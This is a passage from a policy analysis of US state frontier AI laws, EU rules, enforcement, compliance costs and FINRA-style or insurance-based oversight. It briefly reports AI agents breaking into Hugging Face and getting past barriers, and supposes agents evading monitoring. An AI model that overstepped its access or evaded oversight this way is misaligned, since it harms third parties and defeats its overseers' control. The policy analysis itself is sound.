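Only the last of California's four categories could plausibly apply to the break-in, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's test was designed to do that, and whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its barriers. OpenAI published an account of the accident anyway, but a more secretive company might have relied on the definition to avoid disclosing it. New York's shorter deadline would not help, because it applies only to incidents that qualify. Illinois uses the same four categories as California.

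Aviation's reporting systems were useful because they collected near misses. If a law mainly requires reports of deaths, the government will learn of a new danger late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

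SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so this part of the law would not by itself protect the kind of conversation with METR that figured in OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a small change that would make embedded assessments more useful.

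### What companies have published

Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But leading developers already had safety frameworks, so their publications after January 2026 are weak evidence that the law changed their conduct. California's legislators wrote in the statute itself that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough or consistently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise observes that much of the law requires practices that major companies already claim to follow.

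More significantly, the laws make some voluntary safety commitments binding. A large developer that released a covered model weeks before publishing its safety information, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law. A developer may still redact its documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

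In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

A company can still weaken its framework. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law allowed this because a developer may make a material change as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer can be fined for breaking its own rule, but it can avoid the fine by deleting the rule first, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting a minimum standard or by requiring companies to wait some months before a weaker framework takes effect.

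### Enforcement and lawsuits

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

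The dispute shows that a rule is hard to enforce when the regulated company wrote it. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had kept its promise. Vague wording protects a developer, so the law again gives companies a reason to write less precise frameworks. California could counter this by specifying how detailed a framework must be, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the choices the state still faces.

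Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns that in less than an hour. In the example of the six companies, each gained $5 million by skipping the safety measure, so a $1 million fine would not have changed its decision. Several violations at once, or the embarrassment of a lawsuit, could cost more. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, enough to outweigh the savings from skipping most tests, if the Commission ever imposed it.

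California and Illinois also set no fine for smaller frontier developers that break the reporting rules. A company with a model above the training threshold but revenue below $500 million must report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses of both statutes cover only large developers. A start-up with no revenue would count as small even if it had raised billions from investors. Anthropic's proposed federal law would close part of this gap because it also counts research spending.

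Private lawsuits may matter more than the fines. Duball reports, citing Wired, that the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in invokes SB 53 to support its argument that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties, but if the court accepts their argument, the statute will have made it easier to win damages under the older computer-fraud law, which aren't subject to SB 53's $1 million limit.

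Older laws also cover harms that the new ones leave out. Florida has no frontier AI law, but in April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. Two people died, far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong, and it is even less clear whether a state can hold a developer responsible for what a user does after talking to a chatbot.

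New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce yet. By December 2026, the European Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use that power.

### Whether the laws have prevented harm

No catastrophe of the size that SB 53 describes is known to have happened before or after the law took effect, so a count of catastrophes can't yet show any benefit. Smaller accidents are more common, but there is no good comparison group. Developers sell the same models in California and Texas, so a safeguard they add because of California's law also protects Texans, and comparing the two states can't show the law's effect. Illinois's audits will have the same problem when they begin in 2028, because they will cover the same few companies that residents of every other state use. Comparing accidents before and after the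 law doesn't work either, because models have become more capable over the same period. The voluntary commitments had the same problem.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on employees' reports. Both will combine the companies' figures and leave out their names, so readers will not be able to tell how many developers the incidents came from.

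Researchers could learn more if the state also recorded what happened after each report. Suppose one developer reported how its agents had evaded monitoring, the office warned other developers, and three of them found and fixed the same flaw. That would be fairly direct evidence that reporting had helped, even without a count of disasters. SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not set up a way to warn other developers.

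Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53's main purpose as gathering evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law could be worthwhile even if it prevented no accidents in its first years. But legislators would have to use the evidence, and much of it is confidential. The public can't obtain the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks under California's public records law.

### What compliance costs

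The available cost figures are mostly for AI systems other than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated what the AI Act would cost makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system costing €170,000, it expected them to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checking that they were met. Together that is about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. The estimate predates the act's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover what frontier developers pay.

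The state laws probably cost those developers little. Because the laws overlap so much, Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying with the other two won't need to spend significantly more to comply with the Illinois act for more than a year. The audits will cost more, and Illinois will divide the cost of running its scheme among the large developers.

The thresholds exclude most small companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition imposes needless rules on relatively harmless models. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, so an outdated threshold could last for some time.

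Delay has been the more visible problem in Europe. The code of practice was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due in August 2026. Under the proposal, some could be delayed until December 2027 and others until August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to, and the people the rules were meant to protect would wait longer for that protection. The proposal kept the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

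Regulation can also lead companies to withhold products from users. In 2024 Meta blamed unpredictable regulation for its decision not to offer the EU models that could process images as well as text. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, where Europe's strict law is much older than its AI law.

That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and offers the closest measured evidence on whether regulating technology companies helps the largest ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside firms supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop the small ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 per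 cent.

The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 0.36, an increase of 19 per cent. The effect of the GDPR was about as large as the loss of a minor competitor in a market of four. By the end of 2018 the overall increase had disappeared, but the increase among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely, persisted.

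The effect on new products was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the missing apps may have misused people's data, and the study did not measure what users gained in privacy.

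These results apply only partly to frontier AI laws, because the GDPR covers companies of every size, from two-person app studios to Google. The American state laws would exempt such small studios. The GDPR evidence therefore supports thresholds more than it counts against regulation. It also suggests that exempt developers could still lose customers to large ones. Websites preferred large suppliers partly because they seemed legally safer, and a bank choosing an AI model may likewise prefer a developer with a published audit to a small one that the law doesn't require to be audited.

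### Congress and the state laws

Congress has passed no comparable law. Senator Mark Warner proposed that developers give the government access to new models 45 days before release, but an attempt to pass the bill failed on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House accord. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, 45 days is more than a third of the model's time on sale. The real delay would be shorter if government testing overlapped with the company's own. Duball reported on 30 September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

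Congress and the White House have put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and another attempt at a ban failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can direct officials to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal them. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) describes the framework the White House released in March 2026, which asked for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state laws. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that by June states were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones than before.

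The main argument for overriding state AI laws is the cost of complying with up to 50 different sets of rules. In a discussion of Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal law must replace the states' rules because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". California and Illinois accept a version of this argument within their own borders by preventing cities from adding their own rules for frontier developers.

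The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Where the deadlines differ, a developer can meet the shorter one everywhere. New York, California and Illinois also let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. Laws on chatbots, hiring and consumer protection vary far more and affect many more small companies.

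The states' rules may soon diverge, however. In December 2026, California legislators introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Some of the bills' requirements could conflict with the draft Great American AI Act, which nobody had yet formally introduced in Congress. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years and provide for two audits a year, while Illinois will require one. This could improve safety if the federal audits were rigorous and started promptly, but if they were late or weak, the states could do nothing about it until the three years were over.

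## Arrangements that put industry bodies under government supervision

California's law lets each developer write its own safety framework and penalises it for failing to follow that framework. Some proposals would instead have a legally backed body, separate from any one developer, write the rules. Supporters want to use the industry's knowledge while preventing companies from opting out or rewriting their own commitments. No government has yet put frontier developers under such a body, so the evidence comes from other industries, mainly stockbroking and nuclear power.

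Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, would copy the way the United States supervises stockbrokers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a milder version. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers choose among competing private overseers. Trout recommends compulsory insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

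| Arrangement | Who joins | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Every US brokerage firm, by law | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Members, through fees | FINRA and the SEC |
| Thomas's proposal | Developers above set thresholds, by law | An industry body, under a new agency | Members, through fees | The industry body, or the agency if it fails to act |
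| Google's proposal | Companies that have built a frontier model | Each company at first, the industry body later | Industry | The industry body, with penalties still to be settled |
| Ball's proposal | Developers that choose to | Several licensed private bodies | Not specified | The private body, by withdrawing legal protection |
| Trout's proposal | A few major developers, by law | An insurer | Developers, through premiums | The insurer, by charging more or refusing cover |

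### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has relied on self-regulatory bodies since 1934. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, has more than 3,000 member firms. A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop trading securities, whereas a voluntary scheme doesn't cover companies that stay out. Members' fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

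FINRA can change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. According to Thomas, minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Because a statute sets up the arrangement, rival brokers can agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law.

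### FINRA's record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public records to study all American financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

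FINRA therefore exposes a good deal of misconduct but lets many known offenders stay in business. Some of the records are complaints that a firm settled and FINRA never judged, so they shouldn't all count as failures to punish. The study also doesn't measure how much misconduct FINRA misses, because it covers only recorded cases.

Investment advisers, whose work is related to that of brokers, offer a rough comparison with direct government supervision because they have no equivalent of FINRA and are inspected by the SEC. In 2011, SEC staff estimated that an average adviser could expect an inspection less than once in 11 years, whereas FINRA and the SEC together were inspecting about half of brokerage firms every year. Industry fees evidently paid for far more inspections than Congress did. More inspections do not necessarily mean less harm, since doubling them in Gujarat hardly improved compliance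 with the pollution limits.

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed to stop a practice that benefited its members at their customers' expense. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5, so a customer who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid up to $125 more. The NASD owned the market and policed its dealers, but the pattern was exposed only by this outside academic research. The SEC later censured the NASD and, as Thomas notes, required more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

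FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud and was slow to act on Allen Stanford's, which cost investors billions of dollars. A review for FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. But the SEC had also received early warnings about both men, so these cases do not show that a purely public regulator would have done better.

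Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly compared the FINRA model with alternatives and found its expertise, flexibility and low cost worth the risk of capture. However, the SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do the work itself.

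### A FINRA for frontier developers

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory body. Congress would also require developers to join the Forum if they passed thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

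In Thomas's example, if a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the danger or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose fines. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

Unlike voluntary pledges, the plan would bind every large American developer and penalise those that broke a rule. It also answers a common objection to statutes, because the Forum could update a test without waiting for Congress. Thomas argues by analogy with finance that the plan would work for AI, but the analogy is weak in several places.

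Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which would make each one easier to watch but harder to expel. FINRA can expel almost any firm with little effect on its own income or on the market. A body with twelve members paying equal fees would lose about 8 per cent of its fee income by expelling one, and that member's customers might include hospitals and government departments. If every member had a board seat, the board would need 13 independent directors to give outsiders a majority.

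An AI industry body would also find it harder to learn than FINRA does. Thomas counts finance's long history of scandal and reform as an advantage, and points out that FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after the Madoff fraud. Improving a regulator after it fails is reasonable when the failures cost money, but much less so when the body exists to prevent catastrophes. A dozen AI developers also will not generate the steady stream of customer complaints from which FINRA learns about brokers.

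Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, although Pielemeier and colleagues give the name as Federal AI Regulation Organization. It would cover developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations until experts could replace that threshold with one based on dangerous abilities. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances, which would help with the shortage of experts that a government agency faces.

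Before releasing a "materially new" model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and applied appropriate testing standards. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had kept to the framework. Auditors might examine the models themselves, but only once FARO had adopted technical standards.

The first stage would add little to existing law, since California already requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Google also wants auditors to work from a predefined set of documents, but an auditor who sees only those may miss a danger that the company left out of them, as Boeing's regulator did. Under Google's proposal, companies would have a chance to fix problems before the auditor finishes the report. The final report would go to FARO in confidence, whereas Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy.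 Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's summary of the paper, describes the audits as "voluntary", so it is unclear whether a member could refuse one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a stricter plan three weeks after that summary. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first and later be required to release a model in the United States. The proposed body could also slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

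### What the supervisor must be able to do

Google describes the government's role in existing bodies of this kind as supervision with an "ultimate veto". To protect outsiders, the supervisor also needs the power to demand a rule or write one, as the SEC can for brokers. In the six-company example, a safety measure that cost each company 40 and returned 30 would have spared outsiders 240 in harm. An industry body would never propose such a measure, so a veto would not help.

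The power to order new standards only helps if the supervisor uses it. One of Google's examples is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the power grid under a federal agency. The standards were voluntary until Congress made them compulsory after a 2003 blackout that cut off about 50 million people. The agency can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it didn't do so after cold weather shut down power stations in Texas in 2011, and NERC issued voluntary guidance on preparing for winter instead. In February 2021 the cold shut down many power stations again, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

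Industry funding is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded testing to credit rating, in which companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only neutral sources fund decisions about what counts as "safe", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This would go further than FINRA, which uses brokers' fees to fund both its rule-writing and its inspections.

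The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a law scholar's paper on how those limits would apply to an industry body for AI. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, an industry body might be unable to bar a developer immediately. If the body had to act within hours, for example to stop AI agents that were breaking into computers, its supervisor would need to be able to review its decisions just as quickly.

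In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

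The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now plan would therefore resemble FINRA but lack the SEC oversight and compulsory membership that give FINRA its power. It would also lack the SEC's formal process for hearing objections. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has already accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If a supervisor had to publish draft rules and respond to comments, smaller rivals could raise that objection formally.

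### Competing private overseers

FINRA has no competitor, so a mistake in its rules affects every broker. Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. Ball hopes that competition between these bodies would hold down costs and lead to better methods, such as AI agents that monitor compliance.

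Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when somebody else misused their models. Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies already have similar protection, and that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first standards for AI.

If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not normally sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain liable for their own use of models, so the protection would not cover an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

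Shavell found that liability works well alongside regulation because it gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Ball's plan would largely remove that incentive in cases of misuse, leaving prevention almost entirely to the private body's standards. Ball suggests some compromises, such as limiting the protection from lawsuits to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage. Developers could then still be sued over the worst incidents, although they couldn't pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

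Competition could also make the overseers lenient. A developer wants the legal protection at the lowest cost, and an overseer wants members, much as steamboat inspectors under the 1838 law wanted captains' fees. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a negligent overseer's licence, which strips the protection from all its members, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid an overseer that accepts careless companies.

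Suppose a lenient overseer saves each member $20 million a year, and legal protection is worth $300 million to each. Each member has a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident that leads the commission to revoke the overseer's licence. With five members, the yearly chance of losing the protection is about 10 per cent. The expected loss of $29 million exceeds the saving, so a developer does better with a strict overseer whose licence is safe. With only two members, the chance is about 4 per cent and the expected loss is $12 million, so a developer does better with the lenient overseer. Thomas similarly objects that small specialised bodies would put little pressure on their members.

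A commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of an overseer shared by most leading developers, because doing so would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Browser makers gave Symantec more time than DigiNotar for much the same reason. The threat of revocation would also be weak if developers could move to another overseer within weeks. Ball's plan has no close precedent from which to judge how often a commission would carry out the threat.

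A California bill, SB 813, would similarly license private organisations to verify developers, and would give verified developers some legal protection. Thomas objects that because joining is optional, the bill can't stop a developer from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work. The same objection applies to Ball's plan unless the legal protection is worth more to developers than the advantage of skipping that work.

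### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect companies, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also creates moral hazard, in which companies take less care because somebody else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examines when insurance prevents more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout concludes that insurers can be most useful for preventing catastrophes that injure third parties, because customers already punish companies for faulty products.

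In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 billion in damage. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance but save the company only $0.25 billion. If the law requires the developer to carry $200 billion of insurance, the precaution also reduces the insurer's expected payout by $1 billion (0.5 per cent × $200 billion). If the insurer lowers the premium by that amount, the developer saves $1.25 billion in total and takes the precaution. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken it, the premium stays the same and the developer still has an incentive to skip it.

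Nuclear power shows that no insurer offers close to $200 billion of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance, limited their liability and had the government cover part of any loss above that insurance. A 1975 amendment began to replace the government's share with a pool, to which the owners of all the other reactors must contribute if an accident exceeds one plant's policy. The industry has paid for the layer above private insurance since that change, though Thomas describes it as government insurance.

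Private insurers now cover $500 million per site, and the pool can add roughly $158 million for each reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion. An American accident on that scale would exhaust the pool, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. The law gives every owner a financial stake in the others' safety, but it gives them no added reason to consider outsiders' losses above the pool's limit.

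It is also hard to say how much the insurance improved safety. Thomas notes that it did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and nobody can separate its later effect from those of INPO and tighter federal oversight.

Very large losses are hard to price when they are rare, because insurers have so little data on them. For a developer with $10 billion of cover, the average yearly payout is $10 million if the yearly chance of a total loss is 1 in 1,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 100. If six developers operate for five years, the chance that none has such a loss is 97 per cent at the lower risk and 74 per cent at the higher. Five years without a loss would therefore hardly help an insurer choose between premiums that differ tenfold. By contrast, a car insurer that expects 50,000 separate accidents a year can usually predict the number to within 1 per cent.

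The insurer must also be able to pay the $10 billion at once. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the cover costs $500 million a year on top of expected losses. Several developers might also suffer losses together if their models shared a flaw.

Even if an insurer's prices only roughly reflect the risk, it can reduce harm by refusing to cover companies that don't take basic precautions. According to Thomas, insurers against computer crime succeeded in this after decades of failure by requiring measures such as prompt software updates. Those measures were already known to work, but experts still disagree about which precautions would prevent a loss of control of frontier AI, so an insurer would have fewer precautions to require.

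Ordinary insurers usually exclude catastrophes, so Trout wants a law that leads a few major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. With no competitors, this insurer would not have to underprice the risk to win business. The law would forbid a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because such an insurer would have little reason to be strict with its owner.

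In a mutual insurer owned equally by six AI developers, each member would bear about a sixth of the others' insured losses, which gives them a good reason to check one another's work. But if the law required developers to have insurance and only the mutual offered it, the mutual could shut a developer down by refusing to cover it. Because that developer's rivals would own the mutual, the government would have to supervise its decisions, much as the SEC supervises FINRA's.
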